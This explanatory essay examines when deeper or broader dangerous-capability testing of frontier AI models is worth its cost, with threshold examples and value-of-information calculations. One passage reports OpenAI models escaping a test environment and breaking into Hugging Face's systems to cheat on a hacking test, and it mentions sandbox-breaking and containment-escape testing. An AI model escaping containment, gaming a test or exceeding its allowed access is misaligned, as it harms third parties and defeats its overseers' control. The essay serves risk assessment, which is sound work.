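# Diminishing Returns to Deeper Testing of Known Dangerous AI Capabilities

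## What developers test for and what deeper testing means

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. The companies that build the most capable models typically run these tests during training, before release and after release, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run their own. They mostly look for the same few things. The most common concerns in twelve developers' policies are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

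Testing every new model for everything on that list takes money and specialists' time, and whoever approves the next round has to decide how thorough it should be. Another month of biology tests might reveal something that stops a release, or it might confirm what everyone involved already believed while a danger nobody had listed went unnoticed.

### Threat models and thresholds

Each test starts from a threat model, which is a stated path from a model's capability to a harm, including who acts, with what resources, and through which steps. "Terrorists use AI" is too vague to test, but an evaluator can test whether a person with a biology degree and no laboratory team gets enough help from the model to produce a known pathogen. The person's background matters because the danger depends on what they already have. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from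 a Washington think tank, compares the things a person needs to rungs on a ladder. Some rungs are already in place, such as training, money, materials, or a laboratory, and the evaluation looks for which of the missing ones the model supplies. For example, a model may explain uranium enrichment very well, but the person would still need centrifuges.

A developer uses its threat models to choose which dangerous capabilities to name in its safety policy and test for. These are its tracked capabilities. For each one, it sets a capability threshold, the level at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who gets access, or better protection against theft of the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the principle as an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model exceeds a certain capability level, stricter safeguards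 follow.

Developers mostly define thresholds in words, not scores. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom Anthropic supposes there are some hundreds. No test has a pass mark that corresponds neatly to either description, so a middling score is hard to interpret.

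### What the main developers track

The three best-known developers have overlapping but different lists. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories", and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds "Research Categories" for dangers for which the company is still developing threat models and tests. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "Critical Capability Levels" for severe harms and, since April 2026, has included a lower tier, confusingly named "Tracked Capability Levels", for harms that are significant but less than severe. In the table below, misalignment means a model pursuing goals that its developers did not intend.

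| Danger | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds: non-novel and novel weapons | Yes, together with radiological and nuclear | Yes |
| Cyberattack | No threshold in the current policy | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes: acceleration, and full automation | Yes, as "AI Self-improvement" |
| Misalignment | Yes, for models in high-stakes settings | Lower tier only: stealth and situational awareness | Related capabilities are Research Categories |
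| Manipulation of people | No threshold | Yes, marked as exploratory | Outside the framework |

The empty cells are informative too, because a list of tracked capabilities reflects a developer's judgement, at a particular date, about which dangers are plausible and ready to test. METR still counted cyber operations among the threat models in Anthropic's policy at the end of 2025, but the July 2026 version has no row for them in its table. Cyber tests may still take place, because Anthropic treats that table as the minimum that its regular risk reports must cover. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework, while Google DeepMind keeps a level for manipulation and warns that the research behind it is at an early stage. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework again.

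### One assessment, from cheap to costly

Evaluators can't have someone make a biological weapon to test whether a model would help, so they use proxy tasks. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual process. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, try to get the model to do those tasks, and take some action, such as withholding the release, if it succeeds. The monetary cost of these tasks varies enormously.

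Automated question sets are among the cheapest tests. The model answers a few hundred questions on a subject such as laboratory methods, and a program marks the answers. Once the questions exist, a developer can run them again on every new version, and Google DeepMind may use light tests of this kind to confirm that an updated model remains below a capability level. However, these tests measure only knowledge, which is one of several things developers test for.

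The next kind of test is the agent task, in which the evaluator gives the model tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and a job with many steps. According to METR, Anthropic tested how far Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. Scores on agent tasks depend heavily on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between what an evaluator draws out of a model and what a more capable or persistent user could. Elicitation is easy to do badly. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, according to its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought the risk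 that it had seriously underestimated its models was low. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that its staff would not have to rush.

Experts such as virologists and professional hackers also question the model at length and judge whether its advice would work in practice, which a marking program often can't do. This overlaps with red-teaming, a term from military exercises for attacking one's own side to find its weaknesses. Much red-teaming has a definite target, such as getting a model past its filters on nerve agents. In exploratory red-teaming, testers instead look for harmful behaviour or uses that no existing threat model covers.

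The most expensive stage is the uplift study, an experiment comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only other resources, such as the internet. CSIS reports two such studies with different results. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants did practical work in a laboratory, and access to models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed the series of steps. Both results can be right, because writing instructions is a different task from carrying them out. The second study could also have missed a modest effect, given its size. A developer who had run only the first study would have been rather more alarmed.

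Finally, someone has to judge the evidence against the threshold. Rule-out evidence is strong enough to conclude that the model is below the threshold, and rule-in evidence is strong enough to conclude that it is above. Tests often provide neither, and a developer may then apply precautionary safeguards, which are safeguards for a threshold that it cannot rule out the model having crossed. Google DeepMind tries to leave a margin by setting "alert thresholds", which a model should reach while there is still time before the next full assessment. If a model reaches one but the company decides that the model is still far from the critical level, the company may move the alert threshold.

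OpenAI publicly reported its uncertainty about its model Astra before reaching a conclusion. On 7 August 2026, after several days of internal evaluations and some expert assessment, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of its two levels for cyberattack capability. By 1 September, with more evidence and additional tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* put the model at that level. The company now believed that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The designation required stronger safeguards.

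Automated AI research fits this sequence less well. Google DeepMind points out that outsiders are unlikely to put more effort into speeding up AI research than the company does, so its own rate of progress is also evidence. Anthropic makes the rate of progress part of its threshold, which a doubling of that rate can meet if AI plausibly accounts for much of the increase. For this danger, some of the best information may come from observing the company's own work rather than from tests.

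### What "deeper" can mean

People who argue about deeper testing often mean different things by it. A developer can put more effort into the same test, with more attempts, better prompts and further training of the model on that kind of task. This reduces the chance that the score understates what the model can do. The developer can also write a harder test, which becomes necessary once models answer nearly every question on the old one correctly, so that scores no longer distinguish between them. Or it can run a more realistic test with people to find out whether the scores are closely related to harm.

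Success in one of these is little evidence of success in the others. An evaluator might run a question set a thousand times, with excellent prompting, and still not know whether the model would help a novice at a laboratory bench. A long, expensive trial with people tests the model available at the time, and the developer may well have replaced it by the time the results are published.

### What "diminishing returns" can mean

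"Diminishing returns" has at least three meanings. It can mean that each further dollar spent on testing buys less knowledge than the last, that further testing can no longer change a decision, or that the same money would achieve more elsewhere. An invented example shows how one of these can be true without the others.

Suppose a developer tests a new model on 100 hacking tasks at $1,000 each, and has promised stronger safeguards if the model can solve at least half of all tasks of that kind. The model solves 44. With 100 tasks the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 34% and 54%. The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes 400 tasks. The first 100 cost $100,000, and the next 300 will cost another $300,000. Each dollar now reduces the uncertainty by less, but the extra tasks could still show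 whether the model reaches the 50% threshold. If the score stays at 44%, the range narrows to between 39% and 49%, which is below the threshold. If the score rises well past 50%, the developer has to add the safeguards it promised.

Now suppose the developer has already decided to use the stronger safeguards whatever the score. The additional 300 tasks would narrow the margin as much as before, but they would be of no use for this decision, even if they cost nothing to run.

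The undecided developer could instead spend the same $300,000 on outside testers who look for harmful uses that nobody has listed. If the testers have a good chance of finding something that would delay the release, the hacking tasks may be the worse use of the money, even though they could also change a decision. If the testers would probably find only a few minor embarrassments, the hacking tasks are the better use, despite their low return per dollar.

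So a flattening curve of test scores doesn't show that testing should stop, and a steep one doesn't show that it should go on.

### The case for depth and the case for breadth

One reason to test more deeply is the size of the potential harms. The novel weapons that Anthropic has in mind could have consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse, so even a small chance of wrongly concluding that a model lacks a dangerous capability is a serious risk. The models also keep changing. CSIS cites a May 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models can complete on their own was doubling every few months. A reassuring result from the spring is therefore weak evidence about a model from the following autumn, and running the same test again can provide new information.

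The argument for breadth is that tests find only the dangers they are designed to find. Barnett and Thiergart observe that an evaluation supports a claim of safety only if the evaluators have considered all the relevant routes to harm. They think a developer might be able to justify that assumption for misuse by people, given enough expert help. They are much more doubtful about AI systems acting on their own, because such a system may notice routes that humans do not. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes "threat modeling is sufficient" as one of eight claims in its case on misalignment, so the company has to defend the assumption openly. Practice elsewhere seems less thorough. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) treat identifying risks as separate from analysing them, and conclude that most organisations do not list possible misuses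 systematically.

Advocates of deeper testing and of broader testing can both cite the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. According to CSIS, OpenAI's models were taking an internal test of hacking ability when they escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, for information that would help them cheat on the test. The incident supports deeper testing because cyberattack was already on OpenAI's list of dangerous capabilities, and broader testing because the test was not designed to measure whether models would attack a real company to improve their scores. Escape attempts have since become a routine part of OpenAI's testing. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described teams of the company's strongest models continuously trying to escape its research systems, to check that the containment holds.

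Neither argument is about how useful the next round of testing would be. The next test for an enormous danger can still be uninformative, and a further search can be unlikely to find unlisted dangers even if they exist.

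## Naming the result that would change the decision

Before approving another round of tests, a decision-maker can write down what they would do after each possible result. This takes perhaps an afternoon and shows whether any result would change their decision.

Suppose a company must choose between light and strict filters on biology questions for a model it will release next month. It plans to give the model 100 questions about fixing failed virus experiments, of which trained virologists typically get 40 right. The head of safety writes that the company will use the light filters if the model scores below 20 and the strict ones if it scores above 60. For anything in between, it will pay virologists to question the model for a week and then decide. These cut-offs may well be wrong, but the staff now know how the score is meant to affect the decision. Then a colleague asks whether she would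 really choose the light filters after a score of 15. She admits that she wouldn't, because the previous model scored 70 and she would assume the test was broken. She would use the strict filters whatever the score, so the company can drop the test or look for one whose low scores she would believe.

By this standard, the evaluations that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published by mid-2025 were poor. Stein-Perlman (2025) reviewed them in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* and found that the companies mostly didn't explain why their models' scores, which often looked high, meant that the models were safe. OpenAI's model o3, for example, matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and did so well on the other that OpenAI thought the test was reaching saturation. The company concluded that its models were on the verge of giving novices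 meaningful help with known biological threats, but it did not describe the result that would have led it to conclude that they already could. Google DeepMind published scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. The companies may have had clearer rules internally, but outsiders could not check whether they had followed them.

The rule has to be set before the test because anyone who dislikes a result can usually find a reason to discount it. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said that its version of LAB-Bench, a set of questions on biology research, was saturated and that it no longer considered the test valid for ruling out danger. Stein-Perlman noticed that when Anthropic tested the Claude 4 models, it didn't mention this and reported only that the models were below the threshold. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but if it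 had listed the tests that counted before the scores came in, it would have had to give that reason.

There are also good reasons not to let a score decide everything. A test may contain errors, a model may fail because it formats its answers wrongly, and an expert may notice something alarming that no score captures. A written rule can allow for these problems, for instance by sending any surprising score to a second team before anyone acts on it, as long as the rule still makes results hard to ignore.

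### The zone of ambiguity

Such a rule is much harder to write when the threshold is a phrase like "significantly help", because two people can agree on every test score and still disagree about whether the help is significant. In February 2026, Anthropic described having this difficulty with its own policy.

When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, it expected that others would notice when a model crossed a threshold. It would add safeguards to its own models, then use its evidence to urge other companies and governments to act. Two and a half years later, it reported that the capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it had anticipated. Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not establish whether they had passed it. It called this a "zone of ambiguity", with biology as the main example. Its models knew enough biology to pass most of the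 quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not a strong argument that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial with human participants, but the results were ambiguous too, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished.

The written part of a driving test can likewise show that someone shouldn't be on the road, but passing it doesn't show that they can park. When models still sometimes failed the quick biology tests, each run had a real chance of ruling out the danger. Now that every strong model passes, the evaluators know the result before they start, and a longer version would have the same flaw. They need a test that a dangerous model would probably pass and a model of little use to an attacker would probably fail.

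Anthropic responded to the ambiguity by switching on stricter safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025 as a precaution. These were chiefly classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, and Anthropic later judged the cost reasonable. When the safeguards for a threshold like this one are affordable, acting as if the model has crossed it is often more sensible than running another year of inconclusive tests.

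However, a company can't always respond to an ambiguous result by assuming the worst. Anthropic warned that one company alone might find it impossible to put the safeguards for its higher levels in place. It cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which described protecting models from theft by the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". A developer that can't assume the worst has much more need of evidence that rules it out, so a test that could resolve the ambiguity is more valuable at the higher thresholds.

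### Replacing a rare expert

Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, concerns helping novices with known weapons. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns replacing the rare experts needed for novel weapons. Anthropic already treats its strongest models as having CB-1 capabilities, so another test of how much they help novices with known weapons is unlikely to change which safeguards Anthropic applies to them.

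Whether Anthropic's models have reached CB-2 is still an open question, and Anthropic found it harder to answer as 2026 went on. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos, which has looser ones. In its June system card, the report that a developer publishes on a new model's abilities and risks, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2. But it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as before.

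One reason for the uncertainty is that little of the evidence comes from tests a program can score. The April 2026 system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists several automated evaluations relevant to CB-1 and one relevant to CB-2. Anthropic relied on people for the rest, through expert red-teaming and trials in which participants worked with the model.

The November system card for Mythos 5.2 reports an exercise of this kind, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's detailed review of the card, quotes the main results. Teams that included specialists worked with the model on one of two scenarios, with 16 participants in each. One was about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other was about rare earths, a group of metals. Neither is a weapon, so they presumably served as safe stand-ins for weapons work. Graders scored the participants'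 reports on, among other things, whether the plan was feasible, and estimated how long the same work would have taken without the model.

A team of bacteriophage experts wrote the highest-rated report. No report, from this exercise or earlier ones, has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the graders thought the submissions written with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for those written with Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model. Most participants (13 of 16 in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other) believed they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model.

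By the graders' estimate, the model saves nearly 80% more time than Opus 5.5 did, but the plans it helps to produce still look unlikely to work. Anthropic attributed some of this weakness to poor judgement, as the model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated how novel its minor variations were. CB-2 is about replacing an expert, and the model lacked an expert's judgement, so the company's finding that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold seems reasonable. The finding isn't very secure, though, because the estimates of time saved are opinions about what would have happened without the model, not observations of teams working without it. Some teams also had significant trouble with the software and tools around the model, so a better-organised group might have done more with it.

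Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not reached CB-2, but he objects that Anthropic did not explain how much higher the numbers would have had to be to show that it had. For example, Anthropic did not say whether a feasibility score of 5 or 8 would have been enough, or whether 40 working days would have been enough with feasibility still at 3. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether any result of the exercise would have counted against the release, or how close the actual result came to doing so.

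The missing number matters more over several releases than over one. A company that compares each new model with the last could conclude ten times in a row that a modest improvement can't have made a safe model dangerous, while the total improvement became enormous. Mowshowitz worries about something like this, and doubts that the current method will detect the decisive model in advance. The July assessment of Claude Opus 5 depended partly on such a comparison. As Mowshowitz describes it in *Claude Opus 5*, Mythos had not passed certain thresholds and Opus 5 was about as capable, so Opus 5 had not passed them either. He finds that sensible, provided that someone has checked whether a faster model at half the price changes the answer. But if the original judgement was wrong, each later comparison repeats the mistake, and only a fixed standard would expose it.

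A fixed standard for this exercise could be quite simple. Anthropic could have committed beforehand to keeping the existing safeguards if no plan scored above 3 for feasibility, and to treating the model as having reached CB-2 if two separate panels gave the same plan 7 or more. For a score in between, it could have promised to run a second exercise, with more teams and working tools, before letting any more organisations use Mythos. These numbers are invented and experts would argue about them, but they would have that argument before anyone had a release date to protect.

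The wording of the threshold also has to stay the same. Anthropic updated its definitions for both novel weapons and automated AI research before its August 2026 Risk Report. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the new definition for novel weapons covers only whether the model can substitute for scarce human expertise. The narrower wording is easier to test, since evaluators can compare the model with a specialist. But a model might help a weapons programme in other ways, such as by letting the programme run a hundred mediocre attempts at once, and a test designed around the new wording could miss that.

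### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

Hacking ability is easier to test directly than the ability to make weapons, because evaluators can build a practice network and let the model attack it. Still, the early results came without cut-offs. In 2025 OpenAI argued that its models were not dangerous because they solved too few professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. Stein-Perlman pointed out that its Deep Research model scored 70% on those challenges and that OpenAI had not said what score would count as dangerous. Anthropic reported only that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7 on a set of three practice networks, two of which Sonnet 3.7 had already passed.

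In February 2026, OpenAI took the precaution of treating its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High, the level below Critical. After that, nobody needed another test to justify the safeguards for High. A further test could have led OpenAI to remove those safeguards if the model had done surprisingly badly, or it could have helped assess how close the model was to Critical.

Additional testing of Astra changed OpenAI's assessment. On 7 August OpenAI could not rule out that the model was Critical, and within 25 days it concluded that Astra could find and exploit flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The biology thresholds, by contrast, have stayed ambiguous for more than a year.

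The difference probably comes from the kind of evidence available. If a model produces an attack on a well-defended program, evaluators can run it and see whether it works. For a novel pathogen, they have to ask a panel to predict the outcome. Cyber tests still require judgement about how many systems count as "many" and how much prompting counts as guidance. But a company can settle both questions before the test, and the test can then produce rule-in evidence. Almost no biology test short of a trial with people can do that.

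The value of the 25 days depends on what OpenAI would have done without them. If it had applied every safeguard for Critical on 7 August, the later tests could have changed few of its decisions. The 25 days were very valuable if it would otherwise have released the model with the safeguards for High.

### How fast is too fast

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating AI research was very low, based partly on a survey of what Anthropic's own staff thought the model could do. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report and agreed with the conclusion, but thought the evidence was not enough to establish it. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report. It agreed because of evidence that came after the release, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had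 automated research in any important field.

Nobody had to pay for that last piece of evidence. If thousands of researchers have used a model for months and none has reported that it does their jobs, that is a fairly good sign that it doesn't. But this evidence comes too late to inform the release, and it doesn't exist for a model that a company uses only internally.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) gives two reasons for doubting the original case. First, METR had found in earlier research that it was difficult to get calibrated answers from surveys of this sort, meaning answers whose confidence matches how often they are right. Staff might also know which answer would let the release go ahead, although METR's point does not depend on that. Second, METR says Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially without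 fully automating it. Everyone in a laboratory could honestly answer "no" when asked whether the model can replace a researcher, even if work there is already going twice as fast. METR's conclusions cover only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not Claude Mythos Preview.

By the summer, the tests of AI research ability had also become less useful. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, says that Anthropic kept its rating of this risk at "low" in August, but with noticeably less confidence because models had saturated its best task-based tests. Mowshowitz had complained in his review of Opus 5 that the company was relying on general impressions and showed no sign of replacing the saturated tests.

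Partial automation can meet Anthropic's current threshold, since doubling the rate of progress can be enough. In November METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. A few days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz reported both the estimate and the judgement, and objected strongly to the judgement.

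METR's estimate is for Model 4, whereas Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3, so Anthropic could be right about Mythos 5.2 even if METR is right about Model 4. But this offers limited reassurance, because the danger in automated AI research comes largely from what a company does with a model internally, whether or not it sells that model. Someone approving the next round of tests would want to know which model the threshold applies to before asking how the model scored.

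They would also want to know what has to double. Suppose AI lets researchers write and debug experiments 1.9 times as fast, but the company has only enough computers to run 20% more experiments. Its progress would speed up much less than its researchers' work. Progress could instead speed up more than their work if AI also improved the choice of experiments. The choice of definition could decide the outcome, because 1.9 is so close to 2 and METR's range extends so far above it. A more precise estimate would be useful only after Anthropic had chosen a definition.

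Anthropic has also tried to influence the result through training. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, it limited how much the new model improved at certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as designing better language models, and reported that the model performed roughly as well as Opus 5.5 on them. Testing can then be used for the narrower purpose of checking whether the limit has failed, which it has if a later version scores well above Opus 5.5 on those skills.

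### What testing is for once the safeguards are on

Stein-Perlman doubted in 2025 that evaluation results would have much effect on companies' decisions. Precautionary safeguards seem to strengthen his case, because a company that has already switched them on no longer needs a test result to decide whether to do so. But the company still has other decisions to make, and a different result could change each one.

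| Decision still open | A result that would matter | Test required |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model reached the next threshold? | Experts produce a workable plan that they could not have produced alone | Deeper: harder tasks, more time, more experts |
| How strict must the safeguards be? | Attackers often get past them, and the unprotected model helps a great deal | Mostly different: attacks on the safeguards |
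| Which restrictions are needless? | Filters block many harmless requests, or the model adds little in some area | Different: ordinary requests and narrower skills |
| How soon will open-weight models be as dangerous? | An open-weight model matches a restricted model's earlier score | The same test on more models |
| Should governments act? | A result that outsiders can verify | Different: realistic trials and independent testers |

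Deeper testing is most clearly justified for the next threshold, CB-2. Turning on the CB-1 safeguards didn't establish whether a model has reached CB-2, and a quick question set can't establish that either. The Mythos 5.2 exercise was the right sort of test, but it was too small to provide strong evidence. With more teams, working software, and a cut-off agreed beforehand, the same design could provide evidence strong enough to act on.

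How strict the safeguards must be depends on how easily people can get past them and how much the model would then help those people. Deeper testing of the model's biology capabilities doesn't measure how easily people can get past the safeguards. To learn that, a developer needs people to attack the filters and someone to check that the filters are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic discovered its biology classifiers had not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. No capability test would have revealed this gap, but its seriousness depended on how much the unprotected models could have helped a contractor with bad intentions, which capability tests are meant to measure. The Next Web also reports that Anthropic afterwards raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological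 weapons, although not above "low".

Comparing models can also show where strict filters are necessary. Opus 5's classifiers trigger 85% less often than Fable's, partly because they allow source code analysis and block only the search for flaws in finished programs. Yet Opus 5 looked marginally better than Mythos 5 at virology, so Mowshowitz asked why Fable needed stricter biology filters. Anthropic said that Opus 5 had weaknesses in longer work, such as checking itself unproductively and over-engineering its solutions. If this is correct, a virology score is a poor guide to how strict the filters should be, and a long task done with an expert is a better one. That would be a second reason to pay for deeper tests of the kind CB-2 requires.

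Lifting needless restrictions gets less attention, perhaps because answering a harmless question isn't newsworthy. But precautions also block legitimate work. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it acknowledged that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, although they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Fable's classifiers still block most biology research tasks, even though students and cancer researchers are far more common than terrorists. Help Net Security reported that in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic described the new safeguards as equally robust, so the improvement seems to have come from sorting requests better, which did not require finding that the model was less dangerous. A developer can make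 gains like this by testing the filters on thousands of ordinary requests, which is cheap compared with an expert exercise.

A capability test could also justify removing a restriction, but only if a reassuring result is possible and the company would believe it. This is hard when models already pass the quick tests, though it is easier for a narrow skill than for biology as a whole. For example, evaluators might find that a model helps no more than a textbook with growing harmless bacteria, even if they could never show the same for viruses.

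Open-weight models present a different problem because anyone can download their trained parameters and remove their safeguards. A developer's filters on its own model offer no protection once an open-weight model has the same ability. Testing a restricted model with its safeguards off gives early notice of what people may later be able to run at home. Governments and companies could use that time to fix vulnerable software or tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They may have less time than they would like. Anthropic believes that other developers are copying its models' abilities on an industrial scale by training on their outputs, a practice called distillation, and that the copies lack the original safeguards. A rough measure is enough to give early notice, as long as evaluators use the same one on restricted and open-weight models and the restricted models have not already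 reached the top of the scale.

Persuading governments requires the strongest evidence, and taking precautions doesn't produce any. A company can reasonably add filters because it isn't sure, but it can't so easily ask a legislature to impose costs on the whole industry for that reason. Anthropic conceded that its internal uncertainty made for a weak case to others. More question sets would not help. A trial with real participants might, especially if outside testers ran or checked it, since officials have good reason to discount a company's opinion of its own product in either direction. Anthropic also observed that governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth and that discussion of AI safety had made little headway at the federal level in the United States, which even a conclusive trial might not have changed.

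## Calculating what another test is worth

Once a decision-maker has written down what they would do after each result, they can estimate what a test is worth. They work out the expected loss from the best choice they could make today, then the expected loss if they wait for the result before choosing. The difference is the value of information. If the test costs more than that, it isn't worth running for this decision.

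### One decision worked through

Suppose a developer must decide whether to apply stronger safeguards to a new model. In this invented example, the model without them causes 100 units of harm if it is over the capability threshold and none if it is under. The safeguards prevent all of that harm but cost 10 units in engineering work and lost customers. Before any test, the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is over the threshold. This starting estimate is called the prior probability, or prior.

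Without a test, applying the safeguards costs 10, while leaving them off costs 30 on average, because there is a 30% chance of a cost of 100. The developer therefore applies them.

With a perfect test, the developer would pay for the safeguards only when the model was over the threshold, which is 30% of the time, so the average cost would be 3. Perfect information is therefore worth 10 − 3 = 7. No test can be worth more than that for this decision, so the developer can turn down any test that costs 8, however accurate it is.

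Real tests make mistakes. For example, a test might have 80% sensitivity, meaning that 80% of models over the threshold test positive, and a 20% false positive rate, meaning that 20% of models under it do too. In an imagined group of 100 models like this one, 30 are over the threshold and 70 are under.

- Of the 30 that are over, 24 get a positive result and 6 get a negative one.
- Of the 70 that are under, 14 get a positive result and 56 get a negative one.

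Of the 62 models with negative results, 6 (9.7%) are over the threshold. Leaving safeguards off after a negative result therefore costs 9.7 on average, just below the 10 that safeguards cost, so the developer leaves them off. Across all 100 models, safeguards on the 38 that tested positive cost 380, and the 6 dangerous models that the test missed cost 600. That is 9.8 per model, compared with 10 without the test, so the test is worth 0.2 per model.

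A test with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate misses, on average, 1.5 of the 30 dangerous models and gives a false alarm for 3.5 of the 70 others. The developer pays 320 for safeguards on 32 models and 150 for the misses, an average of 4.7 across all 100 models. The test is therefore worth 5.3 per model, more than 25 times as much as the 80% test.

### Accurate tests that change nothing

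Suppose instead that the developer starts out 70% sure that the model is over the threshold. Of 100 such models, the 95% test gives a negative result for 32, and 3.5 of those (10.9%) are over. Leaving the safeguards off after a negative result would mean an average loss of 10.9, so the developer keeps them on, as it would after a positive result. The test is therefore worth nothing to this developer, even though it is right 95% of the time. The 80% test is worth nothing either, because the chance that the model is over is still 37% after a negative result.

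The same calculation for other priors shows how much the value depends on them:

| Prior that the model is over | Perfect information | 95% test | 80% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 9.0 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| 30% | 7.0 | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| 70% | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |

All three tests are worth most at a prior of 10%. At that prior, the safeguards cost exactly as much as the harm they are expected to prevent, so the developer has no reason to prefer either choice, and even a weak test can be enough to decide between them.

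Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to test a patient or start treatment without testing. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two cut-offs for the probability of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the "testing threshold", test between the two thresholds, and treat without testing above the "test-treatment threshold". In the developer's case, if the tests are free, the 80% test is useful for priors from about 3% to 31%, and the 95% test for priors from about 0.6% to 68%. The 80% test was worth so little at a prior of 30% because that prior is near the top of its range. If the tests cost money, both ranges would be narrower.

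These cut-offs may be too pessimistic about testing. Mungan points out in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that they are calculated with a fixed sensitivity and false-positive rate, whereas many tests produce a score and someone chooses how high it must be to count as positive. The best choice depends on the prior. At a prior of 70%, the developer could lower the score needed for a positive result on the 95% test. Suppose the test then caught 99% of dangerous models but also flagged 20% of safe ones. A negative result would now leave only a 2.8% chance that the model was dangerous, low enough to leave the safeguards off, and the test would be worth about 1.8. So before abandoning a test as uninformative, it's worth checking whether changing the score needed for a positive result would make it useful.

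A larger potential harm can make a test worth less. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units instead of 100, with the prior back at 30%. After a negative result on the 95% test, there is still a 2.2% chance that the model is over the threshold. Leaving the safeguards off would then cause an average loss of 22 units, so the developer keeps them on whatever the result, and a test that was worth 5.3 units is now worth nothing. When safeguards are cheap and effective, an enormous potential harm is mainly a reason to apply them, although people often cite it as a reason for more testing. It is a reason to test when the developer would otherwise leave the safeguards off.

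### Why the first run can be worth less than the second

A later test can often add more to a decision than an earlier one, even though we might expect the first test to teach the most and each later test to add less.

Suppose the prior is 30% and the developer has only a weak test, with 70% sensitivity and a 30% false positive rate, but can run it as often as it likes. Assume for now that errors are independent across runs. After one negative result, the chance that the model is over the capability threshold falls from 30% to 15.5%. The developer has learned quite a lot, but 15.5% is still above 10%, so it keeps the safeguards on and the run was worth nothing. After two negative results, the chance is 7.3%, and the developer can leave the safeguards off.

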